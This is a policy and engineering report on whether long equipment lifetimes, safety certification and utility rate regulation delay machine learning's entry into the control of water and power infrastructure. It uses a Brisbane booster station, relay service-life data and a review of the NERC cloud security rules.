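# Slow equipment replacement and safety certification as brakes on automating critical control

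## How critical infrastructure is controlled and where machine learning could enter

Critical infrastructure provides a society with essentials such as electricity, water, fuel and transport. Computers run most of it. Engineers call these computers, together with the sensors and machinery they control, operational technology, to distinguish them from office computing. Operational technology changes slowly because owners keep control equipment in service for decades and, in some industries, an assessor must approve safety-related software before anyone may use it. Both factors slow the adoption of machine learning, which is software that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules an engineer wrote. The delay might give people time to find out what goes wrong with such software before it runs anything that can hurt them. That depends on where in a control system a model would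 sit. A water pumping station is a small example that includes all the possible places.

### From the pipe to the control room

A booster station is a set of pumps on a water main that raises the pressure in one zone of the network. The *Water Booster Site Grundfos Hydro MPC Standard Functional Specification* (October 2018 version) is a template for such stations from Queensland Urban Utilities, a Brisbane utility. A station of this type has two to five main pumps, each with a variable-speed drive, and a pressure transmitter on the outlet pipe.

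The transmitter sends its reading to a pump controller, which compares it with the target pressure, or setpoint, and speeds the pumps up or slows them down to close the gap. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this a closed loop in its 2023 guide to operational technology security, because the output of the process feeds back into its control. In an open loop, the controller follows an established setting regardless of the output. Closed-loop control matters for automation because the system measures and acts without a person approving each action.

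The Brisbane station can run with or without pressure feedback. If every pressure transmitter failed, the controller would by default stop the pumps and leave the zone short of water. A second computer in the same switchboard, the remote telemetry unit (RTU), detects the fault and switches the controller to open-loop running at a fixed percentage of full output, with a separate percentage for flows large enough to suggest firefighting.

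On an ordinary day the RTU mainly supplies the setpoint. In the normal mode it passes on a number the operator has chosen. In other modes it calculates the number from the time of day, from the flow through the station using a lookup table, or from the pressure at a distant point in the zone. It clamps the result between a minimum and a maximum for the zone, writes it to the controller and reads it back. A mismatch of more than half a percent of the sensor's range raises an alarm after ten seconds.

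The RTU reports, usually by radio, to the utility's SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, which gathers data from many sites and displays them to an operator in a control room. Supervisory control sets targets, which the local controllers then maintain. The operator picks the mode, adjusts the setpoint and responds to alarms, but does not approve pump speeds. Queensland Urban Utilities intends the station to run on its own most of the time.

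A protection layer is an independent device or system that brings equipment to a safe state when the process passes a limit. The pumping station has little such protection. If the pressure leaving the station goes too high, the pump controller stops the pumps, but the same controller also runs the pressure loop, and technicians choose some of its alarm responses when they commission the site. The emergency stop button works independently of the RTU, but someone has to be there to press it. A utility can also fit relief valves, which open under excess pressure without software; the City of Phoenix's design manual has a section on high-pressure relief valves. Chemical plants and refineries use what NIST calls safety instrumented systems, which have their own sensors, logic and valves and are often wholly separate from ordinary control, so that a control failure cannot disable them. Some newer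 products combine control and safety functions.

Engineers commonly sort this equipment by the Purdue model, a set of levels that runs from the physical process up to the office. The levels below come from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies. Where the Brisbane equipment fits in these levels is this report's interpretation.

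| Purdue level | Typical equipment | At the booster station |
|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors and actuators | Pressure transmitters, flow meter, pumps and drives |
| 1, local controllers | Programmable controllers, RTUs | Pump controller, RTU |
| 2, local supervisory | SCADA, operator screens | SCADA system and the control room's displays |
| 3, site-wide supervisory | Data archives, production management | Stored histories for planning and fault finding |
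| 4 and 5, business networks | Office systems | Asset planning, accounts |

The ladder's levels show where a device sits but not what it controls, which limits their use here. An RTU is at level 1, for example, but the one in Brisbane does supervisory work. The protection layer has no level. Sorting uses of machine learning by what the model's output does is more useful.

### Four roles for a model

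The most limited role for machine learning is to advise an operator. A model reads data and displays recommendations, such as lowering the night-time pressure in a zone or inspecting a pump before it fails. The utility replaces nothing in the control chain, since the RTU already uploads its history and a copy can go to a server elsewhere. At older sites it may have to buy more, because, as CISA warns, much old equipment lacks standard data formats. The utility handles approval internally. At Queensland Urban Utilities, the leader of operations strategy is accountable for approving the booster design as a whole, a senior electrical engineer does the work, and managers from three other teams give their views. A model that only advises does not change that design and might need less approval. The operator is the safeguard, but a weak one if they come to accept every recommendation without checking,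 because the model is then effectively in control.

A model that chooses setpoints needs hardly any more equipment. It could send the target pressure through the same SCADA command that the operator's screen uses, or rewrite the lookup table of flows and pressures once a day. The pumps, drives, controller and RTU would stay as they are, unless the utility wanted a new mode in the RTU's code. The clamp on the setpoint would still block absurdly high or low pressures. It does not by itself limit how often the setpoint changes, so a bad model could still work the pumps hard within the permitted range.

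The utility is probably again the one that approves a new way of calculating the setpoint at an existing booster station. Outside bodies have a say over new stations. Park City Water, in Utah, for example, requires approval from the state's Division of Drinking Water for any project that includes a booster station, but a change to the setpoint calculation most likely does not count as a project.

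Having the model move the actuators directly, setting pump speeds in place of the controller's algorithm, is a bigger step. The RTU can select among nine control modes in the Grundfos controller and send it a setpoint, but it does not supply the algorithm, so the proper way to make this change is to buy a different controller. The heavy machinery need not be replaced as well. Nasby (2020) reports on a municipal well where the new control system kept two valves from the previous installation.

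The timing of a purchase also doesn't depend on whether anyone wants machine learning. The Brisbane utility adopted a new RTU model in this design because the manufacturer was withdrawing the old one from sale, and CISA notes that some devices now come with AI built in. An owner who replaces a worn-out or discontinued device may therefore get AI with the new one.

There is also an improper way, which uses the station's manual mode. In that mode the SCADA system can start and stop the pumps and set their output anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, so a program with an operator's access could read the pressure and send output percentages, forming a new control loop on top of the old controller. This would take no new equipment at the station, but it would be poor engineering. NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples of how often a control centre collects data from field sites, which may be too slow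 to keep pressure steady. The RTU also does not stop the pumps in manual mode when inlet pressure falls very low, because the utility treats the mode as an emergency measure. Either version would first need the utility's approval, whereas a comparable change in an aircraft or a nuclear plant would need a regulator's consent.

The strictest case is a model that acts as the protection layer. In a process plant, it would replace the logic that reads a pressure and shuts a valve. In *AI and Functional safety*, Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024) foresee this only "in rare cases". The architecture they adapt from an international technical report is expensive because the trained model needs other components around it. Further logic restricts its output, a supervisory component compares that output with a safe range, and a switch hands control to a simpler backup when something looks wrong.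 The owner therefore has to buy these components as well as a new logic unit. Where the function carries a safety integrity level, a grade of required reliability, an assessor approves it using functional safety standards. According to Myklebust and colleagues, the existing standards do not cover the extra steps that a trained model needs, such as preparing the data and watching for drift after installation. They also note that the EU's AI Act lists AI safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity as high-risk.

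This division is less clear in the Brisbane design, where the high-pressure stop and the pressure loop share a controller. An owner who replaces that controller with one that has a trained model also changes the protection, unless engineers first move the stop to a separate device.

### The argument from delay

The case for slowness as a safeguard has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Machine learning can enter the closed-loop control of critical infrastructure only if owners install new equipment or somebody grants formal approval.
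2. Owners replace control equipment slowly.
3. Formal approval takes a long time.
4. People use the delay to find faults in machine learning and correct them.
5. Therefore slow replacement and formal approval protect society from faulty automation of critical control.

The booster station challenges the claim about entry more than it challenges the other claims, because setpoint selection there needs no new control equipment and, as far as the design shows, no outside approval. A defender could answer that the utility's own sign-off is a formal approval. But it is then much less clear that approval takes a long time, since a manager who wants the energy savings can sign at any time, whereas nobody in the utility can waive a certifier's procedures. "Approval" has to mean the same thing in the claim that entry requires it and the claim that it is slow. Evidence on the entry claim comes from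 supervisory optimization that already runs outside safety certification, and from inverters, batteries and cloud-controlled devices, whose software changes quickly.

Internal approval is not always fast. At Queensland Urban Utilities, nearly two years passed between the first draft of the booster design, in November 2016, and the revision that followed commissioning of the first two sites, in September 2018, with bench tests of the RTU in between. But this was a construction job with new switchboards and pumps, so it is weak evidence of how long a change to a setpoint calculation would take.

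The evidence on slow equipment replacement covers how long controllers stay in service, how regulators let utilities earn money on software compared with physical assets, and how fast earlier control technologies spread. The evidence on slow safety approval comes from how machine learning is treated under IEC 61508 (the general standard for safety functions), in aviation and in nuclear plants. But some regulators approve future model updates in advance, and since 2024 governments have tried to speed up safety licensing.

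People will learn from the delay only if someone runs models where failures are survivable, records what happens and passes it on to those who buy and certify control equipment. Slow replacement can also keep a flawed controller in service. If an owner installs one and plans to keep it for twenty years, the same habits that delayed its installation can delay its removal, and a rule that every software change must be assessed applies to repairs too. Advance approval of updates could shorten the wait for a correction as much as the wait for a new capability. How much time people have to learn depends on whether slow adoption lasts, which is disputed.

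### When a brake counts as durable

A brake is durable if it still slows automation when waiting becomes expensive, when rules change, and when a cheaper route exists. An observer could see a brake fail any of these tests.

Cases where the cost of delay rose sharply, such as at a grid operator short of capacity, can help show whether slow equipment replacement and safety certification still hold back automation when waiting is expensive. If the time from proposal to operation shrank and the safety evidence did not improve, these constraints had slowed automation mainly because nobody was pressing to move faster. If the owner paid the cost and waited, that is evidence that the constraints hold under financial pressure.

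A legislature or regulator can shorten safety certification by amending a procedure. A rule change cannot make a twenty-year-old controller run a neural network, but it can speed up equipment replacement by paying the owner to scrap the controller early or letting the owner recover the price of a new one from customers.

Letting a model write setpoints is easier than letting it control pumps directly, and the importance of this route depends on how many deployments use it. A single utility doing so proves little about how much slow equipment replacement and safety certification limit direct control. But if most of the machine learning that affects physical processes enters this way, those limits can remain fully in force and still prevent very little automation.

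The barriers to using machine learning can differ by role within one installation. At the Brisbane station, the barrier to letting a model select setpoints looks weak even before anyone applies pressure, because the command channel already exists and the people who would approve its use work for the organization that would bear the cost of waiting. Putting a trained model in charge of a certified shutdown function is harder, because the owner has to buy additional equipment and persuade an assessor who gains nothing from the savings.

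## How long control equipment lasts and how it is replaced

Owners replace some parts of a control system every few years and leave others in place for half a century. To estimate how much slow replacement holds back machine learning, we need to know how long the particular device that would have to change lasts. Engineers and accountants use "life" for several different lengths of time, so we also need to use the right one.

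Design life is the period for which a manufacturer intends a device to work. Depreciation life is the period over which the owner spreads its cost in the accounts. Time in service is how long the device actually stays in use, which determines how fast new technology can enter. These periods can differ a good deal. For example, a protective relay, part of the grid's protection layer, detects a fault on a power line and trips a circuit breaker. *The Useful Life of Microprocessor-Based Relays* (Haas, Leoni and colleagues, 2019) describes a digital relay with a design life of 20 years. Guidance for utilities in Ontario suggests depreciating such relays over 15 to 20 years. Yet at two utilities in the paper, about three quarters of the relays more than 20 years old were still in service.

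### Service lives by type of equipment

Most published figures for equipment life come from people who plan budgets. The most detailed are in *Asset Depreciation Study for the Ontario Energy Board* (2010), which the engineering consultancy Kinectrics wrote to help electricity distributors choose depreciation periods. Kinectrics combined industry figures with interviews at six distributors. The distributors had no data on actual failures, so their staff relied on experience, budget forecasts and, where they had them, age records. For water systems, *Expected Useful Life of Capital Projects* gives the Massachusetts Water Resources Authority's planning figures, and *Typical Equipment Life Expectancy* gives those of a state regulator, the California Water Boards.

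None of these covers pipelines or distributed control systems, the networks of controllers that run refineries and chemical plants. The closest figure for both is NIST's range for operational technology in general.

| Equipment | Life in years | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Current and voltage sensors on the grid | 35–50 | Kinectrics |
| Water meters | 10–15 | California Water Boards |
| Water valves | 20, or 35–40 | MWRA, California Water Boards |
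| Motors that operate power-line switches | 15–25, typically 25 | Kinectrics |
| Electromechanical relays | 25–50, typically 35 | Kinectrics |
| Solid-state (analogue electronic) relays | 10–45, typically 30 | Kinectrics |
| Digital relays | 15–20, typically 20 | Kinectrics |
| RTUs on power-line switches | 15–20, typically 20 | Kinectrics |
| Programmable controllers and SCADA, water | 10 | MWRA |
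| Remote SCADA equipment, electricity | 15–30, typically 20 | Kinectrics |
| Distributed control systems, pipeline controllers | 10–15, sometimes over 20 | NIST, general range |
| Ordinary computers | 3–5 | Kinectrics, NIST |
| Software on ordinary computers | 2–5 | Kinectrics |

The figures are rough. California expects a valve to outlast a pump by more than twenty years, while MWRA gives both 20 years. MWRA gives control systems 10 years, half the typical figure for similar equipment in Ontario, though some of that gap may come from accounting conventions. According to Kinectrics, most Ontario distributors in 2010 were still using service lives that Ontario Hydro, the former provincial utility, had prescribed at least twenty years earlier.

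Control-room servers have lifetimes somewhere between those in the last rows of the table. Ordinary computers last three to five years, but a utility may well keep a control-room server longer, since NIST notes that operational technology often runs on operating systems that their vendors no longer support. Even so, the servers that would host a model choosing setpoints are probably replaced sooner than anything else in the chain.

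Digital equipment also has a shorter expected life than the equipment it replaced. In the Ontario figures, the typical expected life is 35 years for an electromechanical relay and 20 for a digital one. For household electricity meters, the range falls from 25–35 years to 5–15 for smart meters. As owners digitize, slow replacement delays automation less, unless they keep the new devices well past their expected lives.

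Some evidence suggests that transmission relays can last 25 years. Haas and colleagues, who all work for the relay manufacturer Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, followed 12,761 transmission relays built between 1992 and 1999. After 25 years, the rate at which customers returned failed units showed no sign that the relays were wearing out, and the company could still repair them. The company also tested the inputs, outputs, power supplies, insulation and solder joints of eleven relays that had spent 19 to 25 years in substations across the United States, and all eleven still met the published specifications.

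This is a manufacturer's account of its own product, and both parts of it are biased towards long life. The company does not know when a customer scraps a relay, so one discarded after twelve years can look like one that never failed. And any relay with 19 years of service has already outlasted those that failed earlier. Still, the data make Kinectrics' upper limit of 20 years look too low, at least for well-made relays. When Kinectrics set that limit in 2010, the oldest relays in the Schweitzer group were only about 18 years old.

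### Why owners replace equipment that still works

Most relays are removed for reasons other than failure, at least at two of the utilities that gave Haas and colleagues their figures. One estimated that more than 85 percent of the relays it removed had not failed, and the other estimated that 80 to 90 percent of its removals were elective upgrades. Both had new fibre-optic links that made faster kinds of line protection possible. The first had already replaced every relay on its extra-high-voltage lines and was replacing those on its high-voltage lines.

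Owners also commonly replace equipment because they can no longer get spare parts or vendor support. Kinectrics asked the six distributors which factors shorten the life of each asset. For relays, they gave no weight to mechanical stress, electrical loading, weather or maintenance, and a high weight to "non-physical factors", which include obsolescence and changes in regulation. Gardner, Bettler and colleagues (2022), engineers from two utilities and Schweitzer, note in *Balancing Substation Design Service Life to Meet Changing Service Conditions* that one manufacturer may support a device for decades while another plans for ten years and then stops issuing security updates.

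An owner can also buy a device that is already near the end of its support. In *Life expectancy of microprocessor-based protective relays (IED)*, a thread on an engineers' forum, the user oldfieldguy asked what to tell managers about relays over twenty years old that had begun to fail occasionally. Someone warned in reply that vendors discount a product line they are about to drop, so a relay can be obsolete before a long project is finished. This is only an anecdote, but it agrees with the Brisbane utility's experience of a discontinued RTU.

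Owners don't have to replace equipment when its support ends. If it can no longer take security patches, NIST advises them to consider other protection, such as a firewall that inspects the traffic reaching it. Security rules can give owners a stronger reason to replace equipment. One of the utilities in the Schweitzer paper replaced relays partly because new regulations required more communication and reporting. NIST also notes that old devices may lack the memory and computing power for added security functions. An owner who has to add those functions may need new hardware.

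Owners often time replacements around other work. NIST says that they must often schedule outages of operational technology days or weeks ahead. Planning can take longer on the transmission grid. In a survey of utilities for EPRI's *Development of Low-Maintenance Protection and Control Systems* (2011), one respondent needed between 45 days and six months to study the effect of taking equipment out of service for a test. Because outages are expensive, owners combine jobs. When a utility rebuilds a substation or installs a new transformer, it typically replaces the protection equipment too, whatever its age.

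Some utilities tie replacement to the testing calendar. One utility in the Schweitzer paper tests each relay after 12 years. At 24 years, it either replaces the relay or tests it again and lists it for replacement before the next test is due. Gardner and colleagues describe a faster schedule, with a test at six years and replacement at twelve, which halves the maintenance testing and moves the cost to the capital budget. How regulators treat that budget affects the choice. Gardner and colleagues also observe that utilities sometimes replace a whole fleet of relays, meters and RTUs at once while the devices have years of use left, and that some of the devices are later auctioned on eBay. They suggest that utilities will have to modernize their designs to attract young engineers.

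A utility that decides to replace its relays every 12 years instead of every 24 doubles its replacement rate, even if the hardware is the same. Replacement is therefore slow partly because of budgets and habits, which owners can change much faster than relays wear out.

### How fast a fleet turns over

Suppose every device lasts exactly L years and the owner bought the same number each year, so ages are spread evenly from zero to L. After t years, the owner has replaced t/L of the fleet. If the devices last 25 years, the owner replaces 20 percent of them in five years. If they last 10 years, MWRA's figure for water controllers, the owner replaces half in that time. Computers that last four years are all replaced within five years.

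Under the same assumption, the share of equipment older than a years is 1 − a/L, so the ages of equipment now in service give an estimate of L. In 2019 Newton-Evans, a market research company, asked North American utilities what share of their relays had been in service for more than 15 years. T&D World's *Research Study* (2019) reports an average of 44 percent. Setting 1 − 15/L equal to 0.44 gives a life of about 27 years, which means that 19 percent of relays are replaced in five years. The average was 61 percent among Canadian utilities, which implies a life of about 38 years, and 25 percent among US cooperatives, which implies 20 years.

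These estimates depend on the accuracy of the utilities' answers, and the question asked for a "best guess". *A Researcher's Perspective on the North American Protective Relay Marketplace* (Newton, 2019) reports a sample of 55 utilities, so the Canadian and cooperative averages must come from even fewer. The overall average seems to count a small cooperative equally with a utility that owns tens of thousands of relays, so it may differ noticeably from the average across all the continent's relays. If the fleet is growing, it contains extra young relays, and the true life would be longer than 27 years.

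The change since the company's previous survey is harder to fit to the model. In 2016, 55 percent of respondents said that more than half of their relays had served over 15 years, but in 2019 only 35 percent did. If service lives were constant and ages evenly spread, that share would not change. Either different utilities answered or many of them had replaced old relays in large batches, and the published results do not show which.

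The assumption of a fixed life is also doubtful when owners remove most relays for reasons other than wear. The opposite extreme is to assume that every relay has the same chance of removal each year, regardless of its age. The share older than 15 years would then be e^(−15/m), where m is the average life, and an answer of 44 percent would imply an average of only 18 years. Turnover in the first five years rises only from 19 to 24 percent under this assumption, but the difference is larger later. In year 27, when the last of today's relays would be removed if lives were fixed, 23 percent would still be in service.

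The Schweitzer paper provides a partial check on these two assumptions. Random removal at that rate would leave at most a third of relays in service past 20 years, while a fixed life of 27 years would leave all of them. The observed figure is about 75 percent, somewhat closer to the fixed life, but this is weak evidence because it comes from two utilities in a vendor's paper. The choice of assumption hardly matters for a forecast of five or ten years, and a reasonable estimate is that roughly a fifth of relays will be replaced in five years.

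If relays last 25 years, five years of purchases replace a fifth of the fleet, so new relays could bring machine learning to at most a fifth of the fleet in that time. If one new relay in ten contained a trained model, those purchases would put models into 2 percent of the fleet.

### New software in old hardware

The model counts physical devices, but an owner can change what a device does without replacing it. Gardner and colleagues recommend using protection and control devices that last 25 to 30 years and updating their firmware, the software stored inside the device, whenever the design around them goes out of date sooner. For instance, a utility could connect its standalone relays into a network without replacing them if they already have the necessary functions. NIST also finds that owners improve or expand existing systems much more often than they design new ones.

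Hardware limits what firmware can add. A controller built with just enough memory for its original job may have no room for a trained model, and a relay from the 1990s almost certainly has none. Updating is also slow, because technicians have to take each affected relay out of service, and NIST wants owners to test changes thoroughly and introduce them in stages. But these obstacles shrink with each generation of hardware, because newer devices have more spare processing power. A relay bought today with a 25-year life may run software in 2045 that was written after the utility installed it, so its age would be a poor guide to how it behaves.

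### Bulk replacement after long deferral

Replacement can also be uneven, because an owner who puts it off for years accumulates old equipment and may then replace much of it in one programme. US utilities were doing this with relays in 2011. Electromechanical relays still made up between 50 and 90 percent of the fleets in EPRI's survey, decades after digital ones came on the market. EPRI judged that these old relays were close to the end of their life and that utilities were starting major replacement programmes, but it also thought the industry might choose to keep them running for another decade.

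Utilities also defer replacing equipment other than relays. Ontario Energy Board staff (2016) listed the provincial auditor general's concerns about Hydro One, the main transmission company, including high-risk assets it had not replaced and significant assets still in use beyond their expected life. The findings cover transmission equipment in general, so they are weak evidence about controllers, but Hydro One has to pay for both from the same budget.

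Deferring replacement makes past turnover a poor predictor of future turnover, which is a problem for anyone counting on slow replacement as a safeguard. A utility might replace 2 percent of its relays a year for a long time, then replace most of the rest within ten years with whatever is on sale by then, which may or may not contain a trained model. A shortage of skilled people limits how sudden the change can be. EPRI puts a large utility's fleet at 10,000 to 50,000 relays, and the survey respondent furthest along in replacing its electromechanical relays reported that the programme was taking up most of the technician time otherwise available for maintenance.

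A large batch also exposes the owner to any defect its units share. One utility in the Schweitzer paper owned relays from 1999 and 2000 with a common defect, and the manufacturer issued a bulletin about it in 2006. The utility replaced most of the 1999 units between 2007 and 2010. Because it had backup protection, it left the rest in service and replaced them as they failed.

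## How utility regulation rewards or discourages automation software

Replacing relays early moves a utility's spending from maintenance to capital. This can raise a shareholder-owned utility's profits, because US regulators let utilities earn a return on capital spending but generally not on operating costs. The same rule affects whether a utility buys automation software, rents it or goes without.

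### How a regulated utility makes money

Most customers cannot switch to another electricity or water network, so a public body sets the price. For investor-owned utilities in the United States, this is usually a state commission. The utility proposes rates, the commission hears objections from customers and others, and it then decides how much revenue the utility may collect. Economists call the method cost-of-service regulation, and its formula is:

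allowed revenue = operating cost + depreciation + taxes + (rate of return × rate base)

The rate base is the capital the utility has invested and not yet recovered through depreciation. The return on it pays lenders and shareholders for the use of their money. Customers pay operating costs, such as wages and subscriptions, with no markup. According to *The Power of Accounting* (Brockbank, Ha and colleagues, 2025), the commission must find an investment prudent and "used and useful" in serving customers before the asset can be added to the rate base.

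Suppose a utility wants software that chooses voltage setpoints. It can buy the software for $10 million, run it on its own servers and depreciate it over five years, or it can rent it as a cloud service for $2 million a year. If the utility buys, the commission allows a 7 percent return on the undepreciated balance at the start of each year. That balance falls from $10 million to $8 million, $6 million, $4 million and $2 million, so the five returns total $2.1 million. The table also includes a cheaper cloud service at $1.6 million a year, and leaves out taxes and the cost of running the servers.

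| Five-year total, $ million | Bought | Rented | Rented, cheaper service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost | 0 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| Depreciation | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Return | 2.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Customers pay | 12.1 | 10.0 | 8.0 |

The utility earns a return only on the purchase, even though the service would cost customers $4.1 million less.

The $2.1 million has to cover the return required by the investors who supplied the $10 million for the software. If they require 6 percent, the utility's extra profit is one percentage point, or $0.3 million over the five years. If they require the full 7 percent, the utility has no financial reason to prefer buying.

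### The Averch-Johnson effect

The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson turned this into a general argument in 1962. Let K be the firm's capital, s the return the regulator allows and r the return investors require. If the firm earns s, its profit above the cost of capital is (s − r)K. When s is greater than r, the firm can raise this profit by adding capital, even where labour or a service would do the job for less. *A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism* (1987) states the prediction more precisely: the firm uses more capital relative to labour than would minimize the cost of its output.

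The argument assumes that the regulator always keeps the firm's return at s. In practice, rates usually stay fixed between rate cases, and a utility that cuts its operating costs during that time keeps the savings. This weakens the bias, especially when rate cases are far apart.

Early tests of the Averch-Johnson effect gave conflicting results. The 1987 paper lists four studies from the 1970s that found that electric utilities used too much capital. But *Has the Averch-Johnson Effect Been Empirically Verified?*, a Caltech working paper, criticized three studies that claimed to confirm the effect, modified the method of one of them and found no capital bias. More recently, Dunkle Werner and Jarvis used a large database of US rate cases in *Rate of return regulation revisited* and found that allowed returns on equity exceed several benchmarks for the cost of capital, which is the condition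 the theory needs. A rise of one percentage point in the allowed return was associated with 2 to 4 percent more capital assets. They also found that utilities time their rate cases so that allowed returns follow rising capital costs faster than falling ones.

This is good evidence that utilities respond to the return, but it doesn't show that the extra capital was wasteful. A return on capital favours new relays, controllers and servers, so it could speed up equipment replacement, but it discourages software that lets a utility avoid buying equipment. For example, if better voltage control let a utility postpone a $100 million line, and the allowed return exceeded the return investors require by one percentage point, shareholders would give up $1 million for each year of delay.

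The Newton-Evans survey gives some reason to doubt that returns drive replacement. US cooperatives belong to their customers and have no outside shareholders to reward, yet those surveyed had a smaller share of old relays than the average utility. The sample was small, so this is only a hint.

### Paying for cloud software

US companies used to capitalize most software on their own computers and treat cloud services as an operating cost. In 2016, the National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners (NARUC) passed a resolution encouraging state commissions to let utilities earn a return on cloud software as well, Utility Dive reported. In 2018, the body that writes US accounting standards allowed companies to capitalize the cost of setting up a cloud service. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) allowed the same treatment in utilities' regulatory accounts in December 2019.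 The subscription itself usually remains an operating cost, and each state commission still decides what enters the rate base.

To test whether these changes mattered, Brockbank and colleagues searched 174 rate cases from 71 utilities. The number that mentioned cloud computing or software as a service rose sharply from 2018. They then compared 41 utilities that probably had approval to capitalize cloud costs with 15 that had not asked. The 41 utilities' recorded cloud spending rose from about $3 million in 2017 to $81.7 million in 2022. Their average outages also shortened by 46 to 55 minutes relative to the comparison group, but outages were no less frequent.

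The spending figures probably overstate the change. Brockbank and colleagues counted only regulatory assets, which are costs that a commission has agreed to let the utility recover later, whose descriptions contained words such as "cloud", "data" or "system". A utility that pays for cloud services from its operating budget shows zero on this measure, as all 15 comparison utilities did. Some of the apparent growth may therefore be existing spending reclassified as regulatory assets. The outage result depends on the same small comparison group, and faster repairs could have many causes besides cloud software.

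Surveys suggest that the return a utility can earn affects its choice of software. In a survey of 152 US utilities cited by Brockbank and colleagues, 58 percent of respondents said their utility had chosen on-site software over the cloud because it could not earn a return on the cloud. But the lack of a return did not stop utilities from adopting cloud services. Illinois regulators voted down a rule on capitalizing these services partly because a growing number of utilities were already using them without the rule, according to Greentech Media's *Utility Cloud Computing's Capex Problem*.

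A presentation that NARUC published argues that capitalizing cloud services would pay investors twice, because utilities already earn a return on these services through working capital, the money that covers the gap between paying suppliers and collecting from customers. In the example above, a utility that paid its $2 million subscription at the start of each year and collected the money evenly would have $1 million tied up on average. At 7 percent, it would earn $350,000 over five years. That is far below the $2.1 million from buying, but the utility would also have far less money tied up.

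In 2016, New York let utilities capitalize prepaid cloud contracts, as Utility Dive describes. A utility that prepaid five years of the rented software would have $10 million in its rate base and earn the same $2.1 million as if it had bought the software. This removes the bias against the cloud option but raises its price for customers, unless the vendor gives a large enough discount for early payment. Utility Dive also lists schemes in which the utility shares the savings with customers or keeps all of them until the next rate case. A commission can instead pay for results, such as fewer outages or a lower peak load, and let the utility choose the method. The commission then has to separate the software's effect from other influences, such as a mild summer.

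Britain changed the formula in 2013. Its energy regulator, Ofgem, now adds a preset share of a network company's total expenditure to the asset base and lets the company recover the rest straight away. If the share is 70 percent, $10 million of spending adds $7 million to the asset base whether the company buys software or rents it. A company that spends less than its total allowance also keeps part of the saving. These rules remove most of the accounting reason to prefer hardware, but they do not remove the fear of causing a blackout.

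### Caution as incentive and as culture

A utility can refuse useful automation for sound financial reasons. Suppose the setpoint software saves $1 million a year and the next rate case is three years away. The utility keeps $3 million before the commission lowers rates and passes later savings to customers. Suppose the software also has a 2 percent chance each year of causing an outage for which the commission would find the utility imprudent and make shareholders pay $20 million. Over ten years, the expected loss to shareholders is $4 million. The software saves $10 million in that time, so society would gain, but the utility would expect to lose $1 million.

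Culture here means the caution that would remain if the utility kept enough of the savings to cover its risk. The evidence rarely separates culture from incentives. Brockbank and colleagues surveyed 18 industry workers, whose most common explanations for hesitating over cloud computing included a preference for capital improvements over technological ones, worries about rate approval, and security. The preference for capital could be a habit or a response to the revenue formula. In the survey, 86 percent thought that approval to include cloud costs in the rate base would make investment more likely, which points towards incentives, but the sample is tiny.

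People in the industry also say attitudes are changing. Jeremy Renshaw of EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, told Utility Dive in early 2025 that executives who had been sceptical of AI even five years earlier were now using it in innovative projects. A manager at Avista, a utility in the northwestern United States, said the company's adoption of outside AI products "began with a mindset". Both have reasons to present the industry as modern. If they are right, though, the industry's culture can change several times before a single relay is due for replacement.

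Most community water systems in the United States serve a few thousand people or fewer. Many belong to a town or district and have no shareholders, so the Averch-Johnson argument does not apply to them. They can still favour equipment, because the main federal loan programme for drinking water pays for construction and equipment but not for routine operating costs. A town could borrow cheaply to buy a new pump controller but have to pay for a software subscription out of water bills.

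Staffing also affects how utilities adopt automation software. A large power company can assign engineers to test a model and lawyers to defend its cost before a commission. A town with two operators probably relies on its equipment vendor for both the product and the advice, so it may be slow to seek out machine learning but quick to accept it as a standard feature of a replacement controller.

### Security rules and the cloud

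Large power companies in North America must also follow security rules that make some cloud services impractical. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for the bulk power system (large generators, the transmission grid and their control centres). According to Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026), NERC filed the original standards with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission in 2006, and they are based on the assumption that a utility owns and controls its critical hardware.

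Compliance is hard to prove in the cloud because the standards require a utility to identify and protect individual programmable devices, while a cloud provider may move a program among thousands of shared servers. Tom Alrich, who writes about these rules, argued in Energy Central's *What cloud risks does CIP need to address* that most cloud use is impossible for systems that NERC rates as high or medium impact. Over 100 requirements and parts of requirements apply to such systems, and providers cannot supply the evidence of compliance.

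The rules are looser for some uses of the cloud. Control centres with a low impact rating can run there, and since January 2024 utilities have been able to store sensitive information about higher-rated systems there too (Faulhefer, 2026, *BCSI in the Cloud*). Alrich knew of only a few cases of either, and attributed this to a lack of official guidance on how to comply. The low uptake seems to reflect caution about audits, since the rules already allowed both uses.

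NERC began drafting new cloud rules in 2024, citing access to better security tools, many of which now run in the cloud (NERC, 2024). Folkerth (2026), a member of the drafting team, adds in *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services* that on-site versions of some tools are becoming less capable and more expensive. He also reports that some small companies already run generators from cloud-based control centres and are growing past 1,500 megawatts, the threshold for medium impact. Even if the rules don't change, vendors can make compliance harder by dropping products that comply.

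The team first tried to amend the existing standards and gave up in August 2025 because too much would have to change. It then proposed a parallel "100-series" that sets security objectives and lets each utility document how it meets them. In *What I am proposing for cloud "regulation"*, Alrich doubted in November 2025 that the team would ever finish. NERC raised the project to high priority two months later. Folkerth gave September 2026 as the target for a first ballot, and Morgan Lewis reports a goal of finishing by the end of 2027.

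By August 2026 the team had published drafts of four standards for informal comment, and HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026) reported that a ballot was expected later in the year. In late November, Faulhefer still described the series as a proposal. The US Department of Energy published a guide to cloud security for energy companies on 1 December, but Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile* (2026) notes that the guide is voluntary and does not resolve the compliance questions.

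The draft covers any service whose failure or misuse would affect reliable operation of the grid within 15 minutes. A cloud model that writes voltage setpoints for the transmission grid would very likely qualify. The model would then have a route to approval, with a security plan signed by the utility's own senior manager or a delegate.

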